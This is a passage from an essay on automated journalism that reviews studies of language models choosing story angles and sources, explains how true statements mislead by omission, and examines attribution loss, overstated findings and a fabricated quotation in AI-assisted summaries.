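Language models remove both limits in principle, because they can read any text, not only tables, and nobody has to write the angles beforehand. Early research treated them as assistants to reporters. *AngleKindling* (2023), by Petridis, Diakopoulos and colleagues, describes a tool that used a language model to list possible controversies and bad outcomes in a press release. The tool linked each idea to the relevant passage and added an old *New York Times* article as background. Twelve professional journalists found it more helpful and less tiring for brainstorming than an earlier program that mainly suggested related articles.

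A much larger study, *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (2024), compared models' ideas with what journalists had done. Spangher, Peng and colleagues collected about 650,000 news articles that linked to 250,000 press releases, many of them from large companies. To find articles that both conveyed a release's content and challenged it, they trained a program to estimate, sentence by sentence, whether an article supported or contradicted the release. The program recognised coverage of a release well and challenges to it somewhat less well when tested on pairs that people had labelled.

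Articles that contradicted a release more also tended to use more sources, with a correlation of 0.5 (1 would be perfect). The quarter of articles that contradicted their releases most had a median of nine sources, compared with three in the quarter that contradicted them least. Articles that contradicted a release more also tended to take angles that journalists rated as more creative, although this correlation was weaker, at 0.29. These correlations don't prove that extra sources cause a reporter to challenge a company, since an editor who suspects a company may give the reporter more time, which would lead to both.

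The researchers then picked 300 of the most challenging articles, checked them by hand, and gave the matching press releases to four language models. Each model had to identify where the release made events sound too positive, then suggest angles and kinds of sources for a reporter to pursue. GPT-4 compared the suggestions, including its own, with what the journalists had done. The table shows the results for GPT-4 without examples to follow and for GPT-3.5 after extra training on journalists' choices. The trained GPT-3.5 had the best overall scores.

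| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists' angles that the model suggested | 63% | 63% |
| Model's angles that the journalists used | 54% | 68% |
| Journalists' sources that the model suggested | 22% | 28% |
| Model's sources that the journalists used | 23% | 32% |

The models suggested most of the angles but missed about three-quarters of the sources. These scores are probably too high, because when the researchers checked 60 of GPT-4's comparisons, they agreed with 77%, and in the disputed cases GPT-4 had usually accepted a suggestion that they thought too vague or too mixed to count. Two journalists also rated the creativity of the angles and sources from 1 (a superficial rebuttal) to 5 (a new direction), and the models scored lower than the human reporters on both.

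The comparison disadvantaged the models in other ways. The reporters had done their interviews and research before writing, whereas each model saw only a press release. The models often seemed unaware of earlier events. For example, they interpreted releases from the blood-testing company Theranos without mentioning its well-known troubles. Sources that differ from a journalist's are also not necessarily worse. These models date from early 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The link between challenge and the number of sources comes from human reporting, so it does not depend on the models.

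Picking out stories also requires judging what matters. Hagar, Silver and colleagues tested a model's ability to do this in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), using a narrow subject, generative AI in newsrooms. For a week, OpenAI's o3 read articles that Google Alerts had found and rated possible leads from 1 to 5. One of the researchers, who reports on the subject, then rated a sample of 20. The two ratings matched exactly in about a quarter of cases and came within one point in just under half.

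Every lead the model overrated was vague, such as "AI-driven investigative tools" with no details of who used them or how. When it underrated a lead, it seemed to have given too little weight to real-world effects and too much to technical novelty. A model that chose angles for finished articles in the same way would favour impressive claims over consequences and the people affected.

Twenty leads and one reporter are limited evidence for that conclusion. In a separate test, Hagar and colleagues rated leads themselves and agreed with one another only slightly, so there may be no single correct rating for a model to match. The system also had some success. Three of the sampled leads were new to the reporter, and both the reporter and the system rated them highly.

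### Models that search and plan

A model that can search for background is more likely to add depth than one given only a press release. Chien and colleagues tested this with 6,237 stories from the summer of 2025. They gave each model a headline, a date and first-hand material, such as quotations and descriptions of the event. The model could then search an archive for older information and add or remove items before writing.

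The models chose different background from the journalists. GPT-4o found only about 29% of the background items that the journalists had used. Even so, the human articles did not win most often when GPT-4 compared the finished versions. They were shorter and contained less background, and GPT-4 appeared to favor the extra history in Qwen3's versions. GPT-4's preferences matched people's only 72% of the time in a check, so they are weak evidence that the longer articles were better. The models also never removed an item from a draft, whereas a good editor cuts facts that don't help explain a story to make room for those that do.

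The best evidence that searching can produce depth comes from *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a system in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 do different newsroom jobs without being told what angle to take. One searches the web for context, another analyses the data, a third chooses the findings to lead with, and others design and check the page.

One article generated from the 2026 World Cup schedule combined the venues with climate records and warnings from FIFPRO, the players' union. It reported that about four in ten matches would be played at venues where FIFPRO considered the risk from heat extremely high. A template filled only from the fixture list could not have produced that finding. The article also compared venues, identified a consequence for players and used a source independent of the organisers.

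Lin and colleagues also gave the system the data behind 18 published articles from *The Economist*, the visual-essay site The Pudding and a community data project. The system's articles covered the topics of about half the claims in the human articles, which in turn covered the topics of about a third of the claims in the system's articles. Of 53 readers who compared a pair without being told which was which, 39 preferred the machine's article and 13 preferred the human one. On average, readers also rated the machine's articles higher for insight.

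Some of the shared angles may be borrowed, because the system had found and cited the human article in 14 of the 18 cases. The readers were also not journalists, and the gap in their marks was largest for how openly an article showed its data and methods. Lin and colleagues conclude that human journalists keep a clear edge in choosing an angle, but the figures only partly support this. The system covered half of the human claims, which means that it chose different angles, and these could be better or worse. The best evidence for the conclusion is that the system's advantage with readers disappeared against The Pudding, whose authors spend weeks developing a single idea.

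Other systems with access to search added much less. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) tested four systems built on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 50 journalism tasks ranging from checking a claim to investigative research. On average, the systems cited between 2.5 and 4.2 sources per task, and all four cited Wikipedia more than any other site. They mentioned an alternative point of view in only 2% to 12% of their texts. Ten of the tasks were simple fact checks, which may not need one. But even if all the alternative views came from the other 40 tasks, the best system included one in only six of those, or 15%. The systems typically spent about a minute or less on a task, and a stronger model with more time might do better.

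### Thin human copy and added sources

A defender of automated journalism could reply, largely correctly, that much routine human copy has no more depth. Spangher, Peng and colleagues read hundreds of articles about press releases and found that most simply repeated what the release said. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) provides more recent but less direct evidence. It traces 32,789 press releases that news outlets had covered. Of these, 88% were covered by only one outlet, mostly because it republished agency copy or a single editor picked the release.

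It is fairer to compare a machine's rewrite of a press release with a person's rewrite than with an investigation. The machine's version may have just as much depth, and a good search could add background that a hurried reporter would have left out. But a thin report still lacks depth, even if a person's would have been no deeper. The comparison is also fair only for stories that nobody would have investigated, and a newsroom can't always identify those from the press release alone.

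Some readers want only the facts. A senior sports journalist at Thomson Reuters told Thurman and colleagues that some customers were happy with "an unsophisticated product", and that people reading on phones wanted a picture and two or three paragraphs. He was speaking as a supplier, and the researchers did not survey readers. Still, a person checking a final score or an earthquake's magnitude may not need context. This is a weaker argument for leaving out the riot at the West Ham match, because the riot is also a fact and takes only one sentence to report.

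The most practical answer to the workshop complaints is to add more sources. The software company AX Semantics told Thurman and colleagues in 2016 that it could add context to automated stories from a store of general knowledge, and could detect values that crossed set thresholds. The researchers replied that such additions might supply history and fixed facts, but were less likely to supply what was happening around an event at the time. That still seems right for template systems, but it is now too pessimistic for language models, because a model with web access can retrieve reports of a riot as soon as they are published.

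A model may not choose the right material even when it is available. Spangher, Huang and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3.1 the question behind a news story and a database containing every source the journalist had used. Searching step by step, it found about 26% of them. When given the roles that the sources should play, such as expert or counterpoint, a version of the system found 43%. Part of the difficulty was therefore planning what the story needed, and newer models may well be better at that.

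Adding sources also can't give a model information that nobody has recorded. In all of these tests, the models worked from data, archives, press releases or web pages. No model phoned a witness, asked the hospital's midwives why they had left or put a company's claim to someone who might dispute it. The tests therefore measure how well a model finds and combines what other people have already recorded.

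## How correct statements mislead by omission

The Metropolitan Police recorded 60,269 crimes in London in January 2016 and 58,175 in February. Both totals were in a table that Thurman and colleagues gave to journalists at their workshops. A template that compares each month with the one before would print something like this:

> Crime in London fell by [3.5]% in February, from [60,269] offences to [58,175].

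The numbers and the word "fell" are correct. But February had 29 days that year and January had 31, so the number of crimes per day went up. Without the day counts, most readers would conclude that crime was easing, and perhaps that the city had become slightly safer.

| | January 2016 | February 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 60,269 | 58,175 | −3.5% |
| Days | 31 | 29 | −6.5% |
| Crimes per day | 1,944 | 2,006 | +3.2% |

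A 29-day February is 6.5% shorter than January, so if the total number of crimes falls by less than 6.5%, the daily rate has risen. Adding "but February was two days shorter, and the daily average rose by 3.2%" keeps the sentence from misleading readers.

The workshop software could have produced that clause. A template's author could have divided each total by the number of days, then used a branch to add the clause whenever the total and the daily rate moved in opposite directions. But the author would have had to think of this beforehand. Two of the journalists, a senior sports journalist at Thomson Reuters and the crime reporter from *The Sun*, spotted the shorter month when they looked at the table. The Reuters journalist said the February total "looks much better" on the surface, and both said they would have used the discrepancy as a starting point for further enquiries.

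### What readers infer

*Logic and Conversation* (1975), based on lectures the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967, explains how people convey more than they state. Grice argued that listeners normally assume speakers are cooperating with them, and so expect speakers to give as much information as is needed, stay relevant, have grounds for believing what they say, and put it clearly. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating, which listeners work out from these expectations.

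In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. If the passer-by knew it was shut, the remark would still be true but would mislead the driver.

Someone reading about the London figures makes a similar inference. Because the report compares January with February, the reader assumes that the comparison is fair and that the writer has left out nothing that would reverse it, though the sentence states neither. Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, for instance by adding "but it's closed". The clause about the shorter month works the same way. The total still fell by 3.5%, but readers no longer have a reason to think crime was easing.

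Grice's account applies to machine-written text as long as readers interpret it as they would a person's. This holds even though he was describing speakers who mean something by what they say, and it is debatable whether software does. Readers have some reason to interpret a template's text this way, because a person chose the comparison it makes, but a language model may make a comparison that nobody chose.

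On the usual definition, people lie when they state something they believe to be false in order to deceive, whereas a statement misleads if it gives people a false belief, whatever its author intended. The reporter from *The Sun* suggested that a police release without the daily average might be an attempt to "manipulate the figures". Police who did this would be misleading the public on purpose, but they would not be lying, since the totals would be true. A template could print the same totals unintentionally leaving out the average, and its readers would be just as wrong about crime in London.

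### Half-truths and material omissions

Researchers disagree about whether a half-truth has to be deliberate. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly alter its meaning. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's electronic census, which omits that the government would supply them. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines half-truths as accurate claims that omit "critical hidden evidence", information that would make the claim's implied message much more or less plausible. The second definition suits automated journalism better because an editor can apply it without asking what a program intended.

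Tang, Wang and Tung illustrate their definition with a politician who says that unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years and that this shows the government's policies are working. The official rate, 3.5%, is indeed the lowest in that period, but the claim omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count. Both facts weaken the message that the economy is doing well. The claim also omits that hiring was strongest in hotels and shops, but this omission isn't critical because it makes little difference to the message.

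A material omission is a missing fact that would change what a reasonable reader concludes from a report. An editor can test for one by adding the fact and seeing whether the conclusion changes. By this test, the length of February is clearly material. A less obvious fact is that January 2016 had five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, while February had four of each. If crime is heavier at weekends, the underlying rise in London was larger than 3.2%. That would change the size of the rise but not its direction, so most readers don't need to know it.

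Press regulators apply a similar test. The British Editors' Code of Practice requires newspapers to take care not to publish "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information or images". The duty is to take care, so a newspaper can break the rule without meaning to mislead anyone. *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), a handbook from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, advises being particularly thorough with "statistics that could be interpreted in different ways", a description that fits the London totals.

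The handbook also describes rulings by the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which enforces the code. In one case, the *Herne Bay Gazette* printed a photograph of a teenager holding a wine glass, taken shortly before a court jailed her for causing death by dangerous driving and for drink-driving. The headline called it a "boozy trip". Her mother said the glass was plastic and contained Coca-Cola. IPSO upheld the complaint because the photograph did not show whether the teenager had drunk alcohol, but readers could easily infer from it and the headline that she had (what Grice would have called an implicature).

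Two rulings about pictures of guns show when IPSO treats a wrong picture as a breach. The *Daily Express* used a picture of a child reaching for a handgun to illustrate a story about children who hold shotgun certificates. IPSO judged this significantly misleading because it suggested that the police were licensing children to own handguns. Express.co.uk used a picture of illegal machine guns on a story about firearms laws and possible massacres. That picture was also wrong, but IPSO found no breach because it only indicated that the story was about guns.

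A newspaper can't pass this responsibility to a supplier. When several papers printed a false detail from an agency's court report, IPSO held that buying the story did not absolve them. The code makes editors responsible for all editorial material, so the same reasoning should apply to text from a software company.

### The argument and two objections

The argument that automated journalism can mislead by omission has two premises and a conclusion:

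1. Readers treat what a report contains as what matters, and assume that nothing left out would change their conclusion.
2. A system that lacks a fact, or has the fact but does not recognise its relevance, cannot ensure that this assumption is correct.
3. So a report made up entirely of true sentences can give readers false beliefs.

The London example proves the conclusion, which is only that this can happen. The premises explain why it should keep happening, but how often it does has to be measured. The second premise covers both systems that lack a relevant fact and systems that have it but don't use it. The data feed for West Ham's last match at Upton Park, for example, contained nothing about the riot. The lengths of the months appear thousands of times in any language model's training data, but the model could still compare two monthly totals without accounting for them.

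People also leave out facts they don't know or don't think of. A reporter who hasn't heard about a riot can't mention it, and a tired one may not think about leap years. Automation makes the problem worse mainly when it replaces someone who would have been at the stadium or questioned the figures.

Every report omits something, but some omissions mislead. *The Editors' Codebook* quotes IPSO guidance that journalists need not report everything a court hears, as long as what they do report is accurate and not misleading. Research on false news supports this distinction. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the omissions in 500 English and 500 Chinese news items into eight types. Real news also omitted things, but it was more likely than misinformation to simplify a complex issue, while misinformation was more likely to leave out comparative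 data and opposing views.

These differences are relative, and a model did the sorting, so they are only rough. The objection does not defeat the argument, because the first premise requires only that readers think the missing facts would not change their minds, not that they think the report is complete. A match report can omit most of the 2,000 events in its data feed without misleading anyone about who won.

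A better objection is that readers adjust their expectations to the kind of text they are reading. Someone who sees a final score on a phone doesn't infer that the crowd behaved well. Likewise, a reader who knows that a crime story was generated directly from a table of police data may expect only two totals. This weakens the first premise for scores, share prices and other texts that are obviously bare data.

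Knowing the genre helps less with automated reports that look like ordinary news stories, as most are designed to. It also tells a reader only that something might be missing, not what it is. A suspicious reader of the London story could work out the daily rate from a calendar, but nobody could learn about a riot from a match report that left it out. Many people also never reach the part of a story where the context appears. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, cite research showing that people share more than 75% of links on social media without clicking on them.

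### True stories about vaccines

The best evidence that accurate stories can mislead readers by omitting context comes from coverage of vaccination. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that a federal health agency was investigating why. The story was true. But readers expect the details in a headline to be relevant, so putting the vaccine next to the death suggests that the vaccine caused it. The headline left out how rare such deaths were. As with the London totals, readers needed a number to divide by, in this case the number of people who had received the vaccine.

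Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how stories like this affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. In experiments on 18,725 people, they first measured how seeing a story changed a person's intentions. They then extrapolated the results to 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined these predictions with the number of times users had seen each link (MIT Sloan, 2024).

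CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary by an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that misinformation flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* roughly estimates that three million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the unflagged content.

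The difference came almost entirely from audience size. The flagged posts did more to put off each person who saw them, but few people saw them. The *Tribune* story alone reached more than 50 million Facebook users, over a fifth of those in the United States, and had more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

The study is good evidence that true stories can change what readers intend to do, but it applies imperfectly to automated journalism because people wrote the stories. Unflagged content is also not always accurate, since fact-checkers check only a fraction of what circulates. The 2.28 points measure the effect of the stories as a whole, not just the omission, and a reader could reasonably give some weight to a doctor's death even after learning how rare such cases were. Still, these limitations give no reason to think that the same headline would mislead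 fewer people if software had written it. Audience size was also important, which suggests that an omission matters most in a story that many outlets carry, such as an agency report or a template that serves every local paper in a country.

### Telling a model to look for missing context

The most important objection for the future is to the second premise. A capable language model can be told to look for missing context before it publishes anything, and for the London totals it might only need to be told to check whether the two periods are the same length. In *AI-powered journalism*, the computer scientist Anya Belz wanted human editors to check automated news for missing context as well as errors. Several research groups have since tried to automate part of that check, though they worked on political claims and news written by people.

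Tang, Wang and Tung started from 14,994 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Ordinary checking programs test whether the evidence supports a claim, so they tend to rate half-truths as true. The researchers added three steps. Their system first separates the evidence a claim presents from the relevant evidence it leaves out. It then infers the message the claim is meant to convey. Finally, it lists the assumptions behind that message and checks, for each one, whether the message would still hold if that assumption were false. If omitted evidence bears on a crucial assumption, the system treats that evidence as critical and can change its verdict.

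One of their test claims was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". The basic program rated this true because bills had gone up. The extended system inferred that the claim meant Obama's policies were to blame, found that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the rating to half-true. Like the London report, the claim omitted a necessary comparison.

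On 2,000 newer claims, the better of two checking programs identified 67% of the half-true ones with the extra steps, up from 38% without them. Only about 55% of its half-true ratings were correct, much the same as without the steps, so an editor would still have to reject nearly half of those ratings.

Li, Wu and colleagues built a collection of 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. Half of the previews gave a misleading impression of the full article. One presented an immigration operation as a crackdown on lawbreakers, while the article reported public concern that aggressive raids were affecting ordinary immigrants. Missing background or conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading cases in the test set, and a few added words can often supply them.

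The method resembles a step-by-step version of Grice's account. A model writes down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the whole article, and compares the two. The table shows how often three versions of the open model Qwen3-VL recognised misleading previews, and how often they wrongly flagged sound ones.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews wrongly flagged |
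|---|---|---|
| Small (8 billion parameters) | 42% | 5% |
| Large (235 billion parameters) | 76% | 4% |
| Small, with training for this task | 88% | 16% |

The trained model catches the most misleading previews, but it might not be the best choice for a newsroom, because editors who have to dismiss most of its warnings may soon stop reading them. Half of the test previews were misleading, but in practice the share would be much lower. If it were 10%, then among 1,000 previews the trained model would catch 88 of the 100 misleading ones and wrongly flag 144 of the other 900, so only 38% of its warnings would be right. The large model would catch 76 and wrongly flag 36, so 68% of its warnings would be right.

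Four untrained models were better at rewriting a misleading headline than at working out what was wrong with it. When Li, Wu and colleagues gave them a correct explanation of the problem, the models rewrote the headline successfully in 86% of cases on average. When the models had to find the problem themselves, the figure fell to 41%. In a further test, models told only that a headline was misleading succeeded in 17% of cases. A general instruction to avoid misleading readers is therefore likely to achieve much less than one that identifies the missing fact.

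Both tests were easier than a newsroom's task in one respect, because the models received the missing context. In one, PolitiFact's fact-checkers had already gathered the evidence, and in the other, the models could compare the preview with the full article. The tests show that models are getting better at recognising a relevant fact when they have it, but not that they can find one themselves.

One way to look for omitted facts is to compare a story with other coverage. Wang and colleagues' system retrieves similar articles from the previous three days and asks a language model what the story has left out and why. This raised a standard misinformation detector's score from 71 to 75 out of 100 on English items and from 79 to 84 on Chinese ones. In *Latent Causal Void* (2026), Li, Jian and colleagues had a model write each missing fact as a short phrase, and scored two to three points higher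 than the best earlier method of this kind. In *Debating the Unspoken* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues had several models with assigned roles debate what a claim leaves unsaid.

Wang and colleagues also tested their system without any other articles. A language model used the eight types of omission to guess what the story might have left out, and the English score was still 74. A model can thus make useful guesses about missing context from general knowledge alone. But the score measures whether the system labelled the story correctly, not whether the guesses were true, and a newsroom that printed them as facts would be adding hallucinations. Using them as questions for a reporter or a search would be safer.

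The models in these tests are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably do better, especially on a problem like the shorter month. The second premise is therefore becoming weaker where a model has the relevant fact or can look it up. It remains as strong where no document yet contains the fact, as with the riot at Upton Park in the minutes before anyone reported it.

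## Lost attribution and overstated findings

A summary leaves out most of a document's words, and losing even a short one can change a claim's meaning. Suppose a senator tells a hearing that a phone app "may be dangerous". A language model condenses the transcript to one page and writes that the app "is seen as dangerous". A second model, working only from that page, writes in a news story that the app "is dangerous".

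| Text (invented) | Who makes the claim | How certain it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing: "This app may be dangerous," said Senator Hale | One named senator | Possible |
| Summary: The app is seen as dangerous | Nobody in particular | Probable |
| News story: The app is dangerous | The newspaper | Certain |

Together, the summary and the story turn one politician's suspicion into something the newspaper states as fact, although each step seems minor. The summary is not plainly wrong, because at least one person does see the app as a possible danger, and the story stays close to the summary. Comparing names and numbers with the transcript would reveal no error, because the story no longer contains the only name. The story is unfaithful to the transcript even if the app really is dangerous.

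The story has lost both the speaker and the word "may", but a text can also lose just one of them. "Senator Hale said the app is dangerous" keeps the speaker but misreports her by leaving out "may". "The app may be dangerous" keeps the doubt, but readers can't tell who made the claim. That would matter to them if, for example, a rival company had paid for the senator's campaign.

Attribution matters when people contest a claim, or when readers would judge it differently if they knew who had made it. A story can leave out the attribution for a settled fact, such as the time a hearing began, and including it can make the fact sound disputed.

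### Questions about 300 documents on TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found the same kind of change in a test that resembled a reporter's research. They collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then asked three tools five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one for the arguments in a single court case, point by point, with page numbers for the testimony.

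The tools were ChatGPT running GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from a user's documents and cites passages from them. The researchers repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked the resulting 40 responses sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 responses, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Responses with hallucinations usually contained several, averaging four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The researcher rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention.

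Most of the hallucinations were interpretations that the documents did not support, and there were two main kinds. In one, a tool described a document's purpose or readership without evidence, such as by calling an article "written for a general audience". In the other, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, a tool repeated an opinion without attributing it to the person who held it. A senator's view from a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and a worry quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertion. Some responses kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who held the view.

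These two forms differ in seriousness. An unsupported remark about an article's readership would rarely reach a published story and would do little harm if it did, but a senator's opinion stated as fact could easily be published and could change what readers think of the company. The paper's conclusion that models "don't invent facts" is also too strong, since several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations.

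Forty responses on one topic are too few to establish an error rate, as the researchers acknowledge. A single annotator decided what counted as unsupported, and the line between a fair paraphrase and an interpretation is often unclear. The gap between the tools could be partly luck, since NotebookLM would have done this well about 7% of the time if all the tools were equally prone to hallucinate. The tools date from July and August 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of errors to look for, because an editor who checks only names, dates and figures in a model's summary would miss most of the ones it found.

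### Findings that grow in the summary

A summary of research can overstate a finding by dropping the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, discuss a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary gave the correct drug, disease and age group, but it omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also called the drug safe, which the original conclusion had not.

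Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four of them older ones and six that they tested in March 2025. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. Coders marked a text as having a broad conclusion if it did at least one of three things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most", as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Linguists call such a claim a generic.
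- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends the result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, an excess of 45. The table shows this excess for four models and three ways of asking for a summary.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
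|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's main result comes from the models in the first three rows, which overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Claude models did much better, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also suggest that models tend to overstate findings because the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones. That is plausible but also untested. As one remedy, they suggest that developers have their products add an instruction to report results in the past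 tense.

A news story reporting that the accuracy request "doubles overgeneralisation" would overstate the paper's finding. The paper describes summaries written after the request as about twice as likely to have a broad conclusion, but its figure of 1.90 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. For ChatGPT-4o, the summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 in 100 to 80. The odds therefore more than doubled, from 65/35, or about 1.86, to 80/20, or 4, while the number of such summaries rose by less than a quarter.

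The same caution applies to the comparison with human writers. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in these. If, hypothetically, 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice the share. That is still a large difference, but experts writing for other experts set a demanding standard, and a university press office hoping for coverage might overstate findings more often.

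A more basic objection is that many of the changes would hardly matter to a reader. In one example, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated with" fewer cancers in adults with obesity, where the abstract had "was associated with". News stories often put research results in the present tense, and few readers would draw a different conclusion because of the change in tense. The share of summaries that would mislead people is probably much lower than 73%, which is the share with broader wording.

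The wording does have some effect on readers, though. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in three versions: as generics, in the past tense, and with hedges such as "might". Laypeople judged the generics more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. So a scientist may see nothing wrong with "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in a summary, while newspaper readers may take it to apply to almost everyone.

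The closest tests from 2026 suggest that newer models misread sources less, but those tests did not repeat the earlier count of broad conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about papers on how microbes cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers. The smaller GPT-5 Nano made such errors in seven answers, some of which affected its assessment of how strong a paper's evidence was.

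All the models left things out, however, and the larger ones left out more than the smaller ones overall. A missing dose or time limit is an omission, so a summary could overgeneralise without meeting the study's definition of a distortion. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the strongest models. It is not known whether current models still turn "26 weeks in young people" into "effective", but this is easy to test because Peters and Chin-Yee's method works on any model.

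### A year of summaries at Science

Each week, the press team of the journal *Science* sends reporters short summaries of new papers, usually 250 to 350 words long. In December 2023 it began testing whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, could write summaries in the same style. According to Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, an interview with Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, the team chose about two papers a week for a year, some 64 in all. It preferred papers that might be difficult to summarize, such as those with technical jargon, human subjects or a controversial topic.

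ChatGPT wrote three summaries of each paper. One prompt asked for a general summary in lay language, another asked for a precise but accessible one, and the third followed the SciPak team's own template. The writer who had already covered the paper then rated the summaries from one to five on how compelling they were and whether they could go into the press package. The average ratings all fell between two and three. Eisenstadt (2025) concluded in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

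A paper in *Science Advances* found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia that disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". The word "increases" presents the correlation as causal, although a third factor could cause both conditions. Eisenstadt explains in Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* that an editor would have to check the paper's methods to notice the error, so the tool would add to the team's work. She says this kind of error came up several times.

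ChatGPT did better with review articles, which survey a field. According to Eisenstadt, a person has already interpreted the research in a review, so the model only has to restate it. With original research, ChatGPT could restate the results but did not explain how they fitted with earlier work. It also called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team eventually instructed it to stop.

The ratings are weak evidence on their own. The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, compared them with their own, and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Eisenstadt defends the lack of blinding by arguing that only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had omitted the sample size or failed to say that the subjects were mice. That justifies using informed judges, but a colleague who had read the paper could have judged unlabelled summaries. The prompts were also simple,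 and the test ended before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became widely available. The schizophrenia headline, however, is wrong regardless of how anyone rated it.

### A summary printed as a quotation

Condensing can also attribute words to a speaker who didn't say them. In an article about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, published on 14 April 2026, the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article presented the words as part of a speech in March, and that the newspaper corrected it on 1 May.

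Willison (2026) reproduces most of the correction, which describes the remark as a "summary of his views about Canadian politics that A.I. rendered as a quotation" and adds that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The article now quotes a speech from April, in which Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats". Setty (2026), in *Erroneous AI*, reports that the newspaper's Canada bureau chief wrote the article and that the *Times* would not comment further. It is therefore unclear which tool the reporter used or what the reporter asked it to do.

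The machine's text might have been acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks presented it as Poilievre's exact words, which it was not. A false quotation is much easier to detect than the missing attribution in the senator example, because a program can search a transcript for the exact words and warn the editor if they are missing, though such a search cannot test a paraphrase.

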